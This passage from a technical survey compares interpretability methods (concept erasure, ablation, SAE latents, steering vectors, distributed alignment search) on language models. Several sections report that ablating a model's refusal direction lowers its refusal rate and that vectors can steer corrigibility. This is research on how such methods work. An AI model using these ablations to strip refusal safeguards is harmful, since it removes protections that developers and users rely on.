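With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. Mean projection and LEACE always did more damage than their random controls, so their results are better evidence that BERT uses these properties. But the estimated importance of a property depends heavily on the method used to remove it. All three methods reduced probe accuracy for grammatical relations from about 76% to between 10% and 14%, yet word accuracy fell by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

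### What equal means leave open

A concept can still be readable by some measures when its class means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance. Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both average 0, but a random member of the first class outscores a random member of the second two thirds of the time.

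After INLP had reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to chance on the word vectors, a small neural network still identified gender with 85% accuracy. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that no linear probe can find.

The means also have to be equal on the data where the eraser is used. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, computed the average activation for each of eleven languages on one set of maths problems. They then edited activations on another set, removing the ten-dimensional subspace that separates these averages. In three of four models, at the layers they had chosen for this test, the accuracy of the language probe trained before the edit fell from near 100% to between 24% and 36%. Probes trained after the edit stayed above 99.7% throughout. Removing all ten directions should have made the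 means equal on the original problems, so the languages probably differ along other directions in the new ones. If so, the old probe's failure there shows only that the edit disrupted that probe.

How much an intervention changes a probe's reading is also a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) switched off 16 SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B that were closely aligned with a truth probe but were not among the latents to which the model's output was most sensitive. This flipped 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Switching off 16 latents that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity flipped 13%, although it changed the probe's reading much less.

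### Plain and whitened mean differences

An independent set of experiments in 2026 compared ablations for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The researcher separately removed a plain mean difference, a logistic-regression probe direction and a "whitened" mean difference, which was recomputed after removing the direction along which activations varied most within the classes. This whitening is a simple form of the covariance adjustment that distinguishes a probe from a mean difference. The table shows whether ablation reduced the behaviour in four of the cases.

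| Model and behaviour | Cosine of plain and whitened vectors | Plain mean difference | Logistic-regression probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | at least 0.92 | yes | yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | yes | no |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | no (+3 points) | yes |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 0.12 | no | not at three of four checkpoints |

In Gemma-2, ablating the plain mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating the whitened version lowered it by 17. For sycophancy in Llama-3, whitening did not change the vector. The probe and the plain mean difference each succeeded in a case where the other failed, even though both could detect the behaviour in those cases.

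The researcher's explanation is that Gemma's plain mean difference consists largely of an incidental difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their style. Removing it would delete the style difference and leave most of the direction that drives refusal. This edit closed the gap between the means but did not reduce refusal. Ablating the whitened vector did reduce refusal, but because its cosine with the plain mean difference is 0.54, 84% of the gap's length remained and the concept was still readable.

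This result is compatible with the LEACE theorem, which concerns whether the means coincide, not their common value. Suppose a model refuses when some component of the activation exceeds −2, and this component averages −1 on harmful prompts and −3 on harmless ones. Directional ablation sets it to 0 for both, so the model refuses everything. LEACE would instead move both averages to the overall mean. Ablation could increase a behaviour in this way, although a rise of only three points may also be noise.

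The researcher proposes ablating the plain vector when its cosine with the whitened one is at least 0.80, and the whitened vector otherwise. Across 22 tests, this rule selected a direction whose removal reduced the behaviour in all 17 cases where one was known to exist. But the researcher chose the threshold on the same data, and two behaviours are too few to show that the threshold would work for others.

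### Later components can hide a dependence

Ablation can also have little effect because the rest of the network compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the model's top candidate for the next token.

For example, suppose an attention head adds 5 to a word's logit and a later layer subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds, for a net increase of 2. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 2, because the later layer then subtracts nothing, so the ablation understates the head's own contribution.

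In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual heads on the broad range of text used in pretraining. They found compensation in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the causes they identified. One is the normalisation step before each layer, which can enlarge what is left when an ablation shortens the activation. Another is a small set of neurons that normally erase the outputs of earlier components.

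These experiments removed whole components, but a concept deleted from one layer can also reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. After removal from the upper layers, accuracy was 17 to 46 points lower. Later layers can copy the information from other token positions or rebuild it from what linear erasure left behind.

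A model is less able to restore a direction that is removed everywhere. Che and Li lowered a model's refusal rate by 5 percentage points when they set its refusal component to zero at one layer and token, and by 45 points when they ablated the direction at every layer and position. Compensation may not explain the whole gap, since other positions may already have carried their own refusal signal.

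Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at the next, so they fitted each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. They removed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured the average prediction loss in bits per byte. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also makes the class means coincide, but does not adjust for correlations between activation entries, raised it to 3.24. The extra 1.51 bits per byte presumably come from damage to other information.

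LEACE may cause such damage too. After scrubbing with LEACE, the loss was 3.57 in Pythia-6.9B and 3.20 in Pythia-12B, both worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their overall frequency on the text used for the Pythia models. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than such guessing, so these figures probably overstate how much the models depend on that information.

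## SAE latents compared with probes and steering vectors

To compare an SAE with probes or mean differences, a researcher must first choose a latent to represent the concept. There are several reasonable ways to choose, and they often yield latents with different effects.

### What "the latent for a concept" can mean

A dictionary may spread one concept over several latents. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) mentions two ways this happens. In feature splitting, the dictionary has several narrow latents instead of one broad one. In feature absorption, a latent with a clear meaning fails to activate in some cases where it should, because more specific latents cover them. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for cities and another for London. A text about London should activate both, but the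 penalty is smaller if only one is active. Training can therefore build the "city" direction into the London latent's decoder direction, so that the city latent no longer activates on London. Switching off the city latent would then remove the city concept from texts about Paris but not from texts about London.

Each SAE latent has two directions, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) follows Haufe and colleagues in treating the encoder direction as a filter, like a probe direction, and the decoder direction as the better candidate for how the network represents the feature. It therefore makes sense to compare the encoder direction with probes and the decoder direction with mean differences.

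Steering with a latent can also make the model write something other than what the latent fires on. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering along its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years. This makes sense for a network that predicts the next token, since a year often follows a month, but it means that the latent that detects months is not the one to use to make the model write about them.

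The features that best predict a behaviour are not the ones that best steer it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) call this general problem the "predict/control discrepancy" in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, crediting the term to Wattenberg and Viégas.

### The AxBench comparison

The largest early test of SAEs against the other methods was the benchmark AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Its concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

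For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses as negative examples. The supervised methods computed their vectors from these 144 texts. The detection test used about 72 further texts per concept, some of which contained a related word in a different sense. Each method scored the tokens of a text, and the researchers combined the token scores into one score per text to compute the AUROC.

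In the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while the researchers added a multiple of the vector to its activations. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The researchers tried 14 multiples for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

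The table gives averages over the four layers. The last column shows how often a method outscored the labelled latent on a concept, with ties counted as half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against labelled latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
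| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |
| Latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Latent with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |

ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method. It learns one vector w, uses ReLU(w·h) as the detection score, and adds w to the activations in proportion to the highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts w so that the edited model gives a high probability to the responses that contain the concept. The vector trained only to steer has a similar objective but no detection part, and it did worst. Optimising a vector for its effect on example texts therefore does not guarantee good steering on new instructions. However, the researchers fixed the length of every other vector at one but did not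 fix the length of this one, which may have affected its score.

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference had 2.4 times the steering score. This agrees with the earlier comparisons of the two methods. The labelled latents did worse than the mean difference on both tasks but steered better than the probe.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether poor labels were the problem. They used the 144 training texts to find the latent whose activity best separated positive from negative examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve, so a latent that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well.

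The detection scores call for some caution. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so much of the task requires no understanding of the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a mean difference between them also captures how the two models' writing styles differ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor steering results partly reflect Neuronpedia's descriptions, which tend to concern individual tokens rather than broader ideas.

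### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the latents had been badly chosen. To select latents, they first normalise a latent's decoder direction in the usual way, multiply it by the model's output matrix, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. This way of reading an internal vector is called the logit lens. They then compute two scores for the latent.

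The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that also appear in its list of 20. The output score measures whether steering with the latent makes the model predict tokens from the list. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. Let r be the rank of the listed token that the model now ranks highest, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They compute

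P = (1 − r/|V|) p

with and without the edit, and the output score is the difference.

One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A later latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model produce coherent text about hair. Few of the 6,800 latents sampled from all layers of the two Gemma models scored highly on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores were common in the last third.

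Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents whose output score passed a threshold:

| Latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Original AxBench result, labelled latents | 0.191 | 0.140 |
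| Original AxBench result, mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Original AxBench result, ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But much of the gain over the original result came before any selection, since their score for all latents was already 1.5 times the original at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain this higher starting score. Relative to their own baseline, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the figures for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 cover every concept. The experiment shows that the output score predicts which latents steer well, but it doesn't show that these latents would beat a mean difference for the same concepts.

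The output score can also miss useful vectors, because it relies on the logit lens. Function vectors make a model carry out a task, such as giving antonyms. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, some of them steered with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens turned them into incoherent lists of tokens. A latent like this could get a low output score and still steer well.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that choosing latents by when they activate can work for steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites, where users tag their posts by topic. For each latent and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens on which the latent was active predicted the tag. They kept the 50 best pairs from each site, after dropping rare tags and latents with an output score below 0.001. In Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several sites steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning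 that trains a small number of added weights, did in AxBench's results. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing latents by detection did not help, but the two procedures differ. AxBench started from a concept and took the best latent available, even if it was poor. Jørgensen and Hansen started from all possible pairs and kept the best, so topics without a good latent dropped out. Their tags were also easier targets, since prompting did better with them too. That is not the full explanation, because when the researchers went back to the Neuronpedia labels, the latents their method had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output score. A latent that closely tracks a topic people care about may be more likely to have a coherent effect.

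### Vectors for detecting and vectors for intervening

Other comparisons have tried to find out why detection and steering favour different vectors. Drechsel and Herbold compared methods that compute their vectors from different information, using 15 tasks and ten language models. For sentences in which the next word could be "she" or "he", one method fills in each word and averages the differences between the resulting activations. Another leaves the word out, computes the gradient of the model's loss for "she" and for "he", and averages the differences between the two gradients. Up to sign, this average is the direction in which a small edit raises the odds of "she" over "he" fastest, on average over the sentences.

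Activation differences worked best for detection, but gradient differences worked best for intervention. The strongest interventions used gradients to change the model's weights, though adding gradients with respect to activations as ordinary steering vectors gave most of the improvement. Interventions with pretrained SAE latents, which the study included for reference, were far less effective than the gradient methods.

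Part of this difference comes from the token position each method uses. The activation method takes activations from after "she" or "he" appears in the text, which makes detection easy, but an intervention has to act before the model produces the word. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE latents using activations from before the word, detection got worse and intervention got better in most models. The latents still fell far short of the gradient methods.

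Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE latents, probes, steering vectors and the logit lens on simple topics in four models, matching the edits by how far they moved the activation. Logit-lens edits generally worked best. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' weaker results to wrong labels, and the weaker results of probes and steering vectors to spurious correlations in the training data. However, a logit-lens edit pushes the activation towards particular output words, so it has an advantage when success is measured by whether those words appear.

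SAEs can look better than probes in tests of side effects. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) ablated concepts from the final representations of image models and measured "collateral damage", the harm to a classifier's performance on images without the concept. A linear support vector machine, a probe that leaves the widest margin between the classes, separated the concepts best, but it often caused more collateral damage than the SAE-based vectors. Most of those vectors combined many latents, for example by passing a mean difference between latent activities through the decoder, so we can't infer from this result how a single latent would do.

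### Latents that match a direction but never fire

Researchers often look for a concept's latent by picking the one whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with a known direction for that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this method in a small artificial network with known feature directions, which represents 22 features in eight dimensions. A latent counted as a match if the absolute cosine was at least 0.90. In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 features had a match, but 17 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for two of the 22 features.

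One cause is that a network with too few dimensions for its features may store two of them in opposite directions, v and −v. Suppose a latent has encoder and decoder direction −v and no offset, so it fires on the second feature. When the first is present with strength 1, the encoder computes ReLU(−1) = 0, so ablating the latent does nothing. Yet subtracting its decoder direction adds exactly v, the ideal steering vector for the first feature. Bal found five such pairs, in which ablating the latent had no effect but steering along it changed the intended feature with few side effects. Training a better SAE does not remove this problem, because it comes from how the network stores its features. Another cause, common in the poorly trained SAE, is that the encoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents and the matching one is repeatedly not among them.

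Bal searched a published SAE for GPT-2 small for matches to 83 concepts and found seven, one of which never fired. That is too few to estimate a rate. A handful of decoder directions were also the nearest ones to dozens of unrelated concepts, so the latent nearest to a concept may have nothing to do with it.

Even latents that do fire may have no single effect to compare with a steering vector's. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how all the output logits changed. In three kinds of SAE, the changes rarely lay along one direction. Latents tied to facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as expected, since the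 word to copy differs between prompts. Hoang and colleagues did not run the same test on probe directions or mean differences, so it's unclear whether latents are less consistent than other vectors.

### Why an encoder misreads a steering vector

A researcher might also ask which SAE latents make up a steering vector. The obvious method is to pass the vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) investigated why this had given poor results. In earlier work they cite, removing seemingly irrelevant latents from the decomposition sometimes improved steering, and vectors for tasks like translating English into Spanish worked much worse after the SAE reconstructed them.

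They studied a mean difference for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Training sets the encoder's offsets for ordinary activations. A mean difference is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the offsets dominate the result. The researchers showed this by also encoding a vector of zeros, which contains nothing:

| Latent | Activity for the corrigibility vector | Activity for the zero vector |
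|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four latents were among the top five for both vectors, so a reader would have learned almost nothing about corrigibility from a list of the most active latents.

Making the steering vector longer does not solve the problem, because rescaling cannot restore components that subtraction has removed. Activations contain components that are present whatever the input, and subtracting one average activation from another cancels them. Along latent 4888's encoder direction, for example, ordinary activations are strongly negative, and the encoder adds an offset of about 86 that brings the total close to zero. The subtraction cancels the negative component, but the encoder still adds the offset, so latent 4888 appears highly active.

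The encoder also cannot represent negative amounts. Of the latents that fired on either set of examples, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones. The steering vector should reduce these latents' activity, but the ReLU sets their negative values to zero. A negative amount of one latent can also look like a positive amount of another. Latent 14004 fired on uncorrigible answers, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Latent 3517 hardly fired on either kind of answer, but its cosine with latent 14004 is −0.82, so the vector pointed towards it and the encoder gave it a positive activation.

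Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting afterwards. Since every activation is the sum of its latents' contributions and a reconstruction error, the mean difference is exactly

m = Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻) dⱼ + (ε̄⁺ − ε̄⁻)

where the bars are averages over the positive and negative examples. The encoder now sees only ordinary activations, and the coefficients can be negative. The final term is the average difference in reconstruction error, and nothing guarantees that it is small or unimportant. If most of the steering effect came from that term, the list of latents would be accurate and still not explain the vector's effect.

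### Looking for the concept's latent in a steering vector

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) decomposed steering vectors into SAE latents to test whether the vectors encode their intended concepts. Shukla used four methods to compute vectors at five layers of Gemma-2-2B for 950 concepts, drawn from AxBench and a set of computer security concepts, and checked whether the matching latent was among the top 20 in each vector's decomposition. It was for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a random ranking would place the matching latent in the top 20 for 0.12% of concepts, or about one of the 950, compared with about four for the best combination.

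Shukla concludes that changing a behaviour is separate from recovering a concept's representation. The low recovery rate is strong evidence that one cannot find a concept's labelled latent by decomposing a steering vector in this way. It is weaker evidence that the vector and the latent work through different mechanisms, because at least three other explanations could account for the low rate.

If the decomposition uses the SAE's encoder, the offsets could cause nearly the same latents to rank highest for every vector. Recovery would then be near chance regardless of what the vectors contained.

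The labels may also point to the wrong latents. In AxBench's tests on Gemma-2-2B, the labelled latents detected their concepts with AUROCs of 0.735 and 0.755, while latents chosen for how well they detected the concepts reached 0.924 and 0.911. A steering vector could therefore contain the better latent and still count as a failure, because that latent doesn't have the expected label.

Finally, the concept may be split over several latents, or other latents in the vector may have larger coefficients. Suppose that a vector is the sum of 21 perpendicular latents, 20 for formatting with a coefficient of 1 each and one for the concept with a coefficient of 0.9. The concept's latent ranks 21st and has a cosine of only 0.20 with the vector. If the formatting latents don't affect the topic of the output, the concept's latent still produces the entire change in topic. Shukla's results partly fit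 this explanation, since the vectors computed directly from activations resembled some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Mean differences from AxBench's training texts are likely to contain such features, because different models wrote the positive and negative examples.

This last explanation works less well for the vectors that Shukla trained by gradient descent. They changed behaviour most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the concepts' latents. They may instead act through latents that make the model write about a concept. Arad and colleagues found that these are mostly different from the latents that activate on text about it. A low cosine also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, as Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors showed. A more direct test would remove the component along the latent's decoder direction from the steering vector, measure how much of the effect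 remained, and compare the result with removing components of the same size along other directions.

### Choosing a vector by its effect on latents

Chalnev and colleagues use SAE latents to measure the effects of steering, without decomposing the steering vector. They generate text from Gemma-2-2B with and without the vector, then run the unsteered model on both sets of text. The difference in a latent's average activation between the two sets shows how much steering changed the kind of content that latent represents. The SAE encoder processes only activations from the unsteered model, which avoids the problems that Mayne and colleagues describe.

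They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, the decoder directions of a larger SAE, after adjusting the strength of each so that it raised the model's prediction loss by the same amount. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects y from the vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column j of M, written Mⱼ, is the direction that raises the predicted activity of latent j fastest. The offset b contains changes that tend to occur whatever the vector, such as an increase in some very common latents. To produce more of latent j with few side effects, they steer with

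s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length one. The second term points away from the common changes. Nothing in the formula requires s to resemble latent j's own decoder direction.

They tested this on nine topics. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text fitted the topic and how coherent it was. The table gives the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, at each vector's best strength.

| Topic | Mean difference | Latent's decoder direction | Vector chosen by its effects |
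|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

For London, the latent detected the concept well enough to guide the choice of a successful vector, but its own decoder direction hardly steered the model. The single latents beat the mean difference on only two topics, weddings and praise. On Gemma-2-9B, the new method was again better on average, although the mean difference sometimes beat it. The method can only target concepts that have a latent, and Chalnev and colleagues tested it only on models without chat training.

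### Steering with a vector and with its parts

If a steering vector works because of certain latents, steering with those latents alone should have a similar effect. *Symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* tested this with a vector that controls how neurotic a model's answers are. The steering slope was 0.88 when the vector was rebuilt from its eight largest SAE components, 2.08 with 32 components, and 1.09 with 128. All three versions changed the behaviour in the intended direction, but the effect did not grow steadily as more components were added. Some of the added components may work against the behaviour.

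In the same test, reading and steering again involved different latents. When latents were ranked by their alignment with the steering vector, those that most closely tracked a numerical value for neuroticism had a median rank of 7,695, and none was in the top 32. Latents related to the concept of neuroticism had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32.

Some methods try to improve a steering vector by editing the SAE latents that make it up. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to judge which latents are relevant to the topic from their descriptions. Those descriptions may cover when a latent fires but not how it affects the model's output.

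Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, label the parts by their effects instead. They pair each activation from the positive examples with a similar one from the negative examples, subtract, and train a small SAE on the differences. Its decoder directions are then candidate parts of the mean difference, and the encoder only processes the kind of vector it was trained on. They steer with each part and have a language model describe how the answers change. A mean difference between unsafe and safe answers contained parts related to refusing requests. Removing those parts from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, so they are more than a convenient description of the vector.

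## Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers found a vector first and then looked at what it did. In causal abstraction, they first write down an algorithm that the network might be following and use it to predict what an edit should do. They can test vectors from every method against the same predictions, and distributed alignment search (DAS) searches directly for directions that pass this test.

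### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The researchers start with an algorithm that has named variables. They then propose an alignment, which is a claim that a particular part of the network's activations plays the role of a particular variable. To test the claim, they take a base input and a source input and make the same swap twice:

- They run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input.
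- They make the matching interchange intervention in the network, giving the aligned part of the activation its value from the source input.

If the alignment is right, the two outputs agree. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-digit addition and a variable for the carried one. The base input is 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carried one, and the source is 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 does not. With the source's value in place, the algorithm returns 32 instead of 42. If some part of the network's activation holds the carried one, replacing that part with its value from the source input should make the network return 32 too.

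Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

### A small case by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden values are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

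and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, then returns "true" if both are true.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Suppose we align V₁ with h₁. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the answer is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the answer is "false" and the alignment fails.

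This is the only one of the 16 pairs of base and source where the outputs disagree, so the wrong alignment still has an IIA of 15/16, or 94%. An edit that changed nothing would score 12/16, because 12 of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. An IIA score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

The right alignment uses a direction that mixes the two hidden values. The network first rotates its input by 20 degrees, and taking the dot product of the activation h with u = (0.94, 0.34) recovers p. Swapping along u in the same example moves the activation from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), which is the activation for (1, 1), so the network outputs "true". With this alignment, all 16 pairs agree.

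### How DAS searches for the subspace

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. DAS learns it as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and start with a random rotation matrix R.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activations by R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
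4. Compare the network's output with the answer the algorithm gives after the matching swap. The loss is the negative log-probability of that answer.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights never change.

If u₁ to uₖ are the first k rows of R, the swap in step 3 is

h′ = h + (u₁·s − u₁·h) u₁ + … + (uₖ·s − uₖ·h) uₖ

where h is the base activation and s the source activation. With k = 1, this is the interchange formula given earlier for a single direction. The experimenter has to choose k, although a later version called boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many coordinates to swap by giving each one a weight between 0 and 1.

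Because of step 4, the error signal passes back through all the later layers. Training therefore directly increases the effect of the swap, unlike training a probe or SAE.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found subspaces for the two checks with an IIA of up to 100%, while the best search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS never exceeded 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. DAS therefore does not succeed with every hypothesis, even when it is scored on the data used to train the rotation.

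A perfect IIA can still be misleading. In a second experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But this subspace could be split into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 98%. BERT had apparently stored the words and not the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the test gives the same result in either case. The same kind of split failed in the network that compares pairs, with an IIA of only 51%.

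### The sentiment directions again

The sentiment results of Tigges and colleagues come from swaps of this kind. They also tested the direction between the centres of two clusters that k-means found in the activations without labels. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.73 in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-1.4b, swaps along the k-means direction flipped 14.8% of predictions on real reviews, while swaps along the DAS direction flipped 53.5%, about three times as many as with the mean difference or the probe.

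The gap is smaller on the other measure, the average change in the logit difference between the two answers. DAS scored 47%, the probe 31%, the mean difference 28% and k-means 22%. A prediction flips only if the change is large enough to reverse the answer, so a method with a moderately larger average effect can flip three times as many predictions.

DAS learned its direction from template reviews that continue with words such as "great" or "terrible", whereas the test on real reviews compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". The direction therefore carried over to new answer words as well as new text, which would be unlikely if DAS had only found a way to raise the logits of the words it was trained on. It carried over less well with more dimensions. DAS flipped 49.0% of the real reviews with two dimensions and 39.4% with three, although the one-, two- and three-dimensional versions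 did about equally well on the average logit change for template reviews.

### CausalGym and its control task

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, ran a much broader comparison, with 29 tasks on English grammar and Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Each method supplied one direction, computed from 400 examples, and the researchers tested a swap along it on 100 others. They measured the effect as

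log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p′(are) / p′(is)) ]

where p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it. They took the best token position at each layer and averaged over layers.

They also repeated everything with a control task, which kept the two groups of sentences but replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give". There is no reason for the network to connect the number of authors with these words, so a method that still has an effect must be producing it without relying on such a connection. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

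| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: mean difference | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

In the largest model, a typical swap multiplied the odds of the source's word by about 31 along the probe direction and by about 21,000 along the DAS direction. But DAS also did well with "dog" and "give", and once the researchers subtracted that effect, it came last of the three. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training.

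Probes did a little better than mean differences here, whereas mean differences did better in most of the steering comparisons. For all but the three smallest models, the researchers report the better of two probes, which gives probes a slight advantage. The covariance-adjusted mean difference, S⁻¹m, had an effect of only 0.27 in the largest model, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

### Why training on the effect gives such large effects

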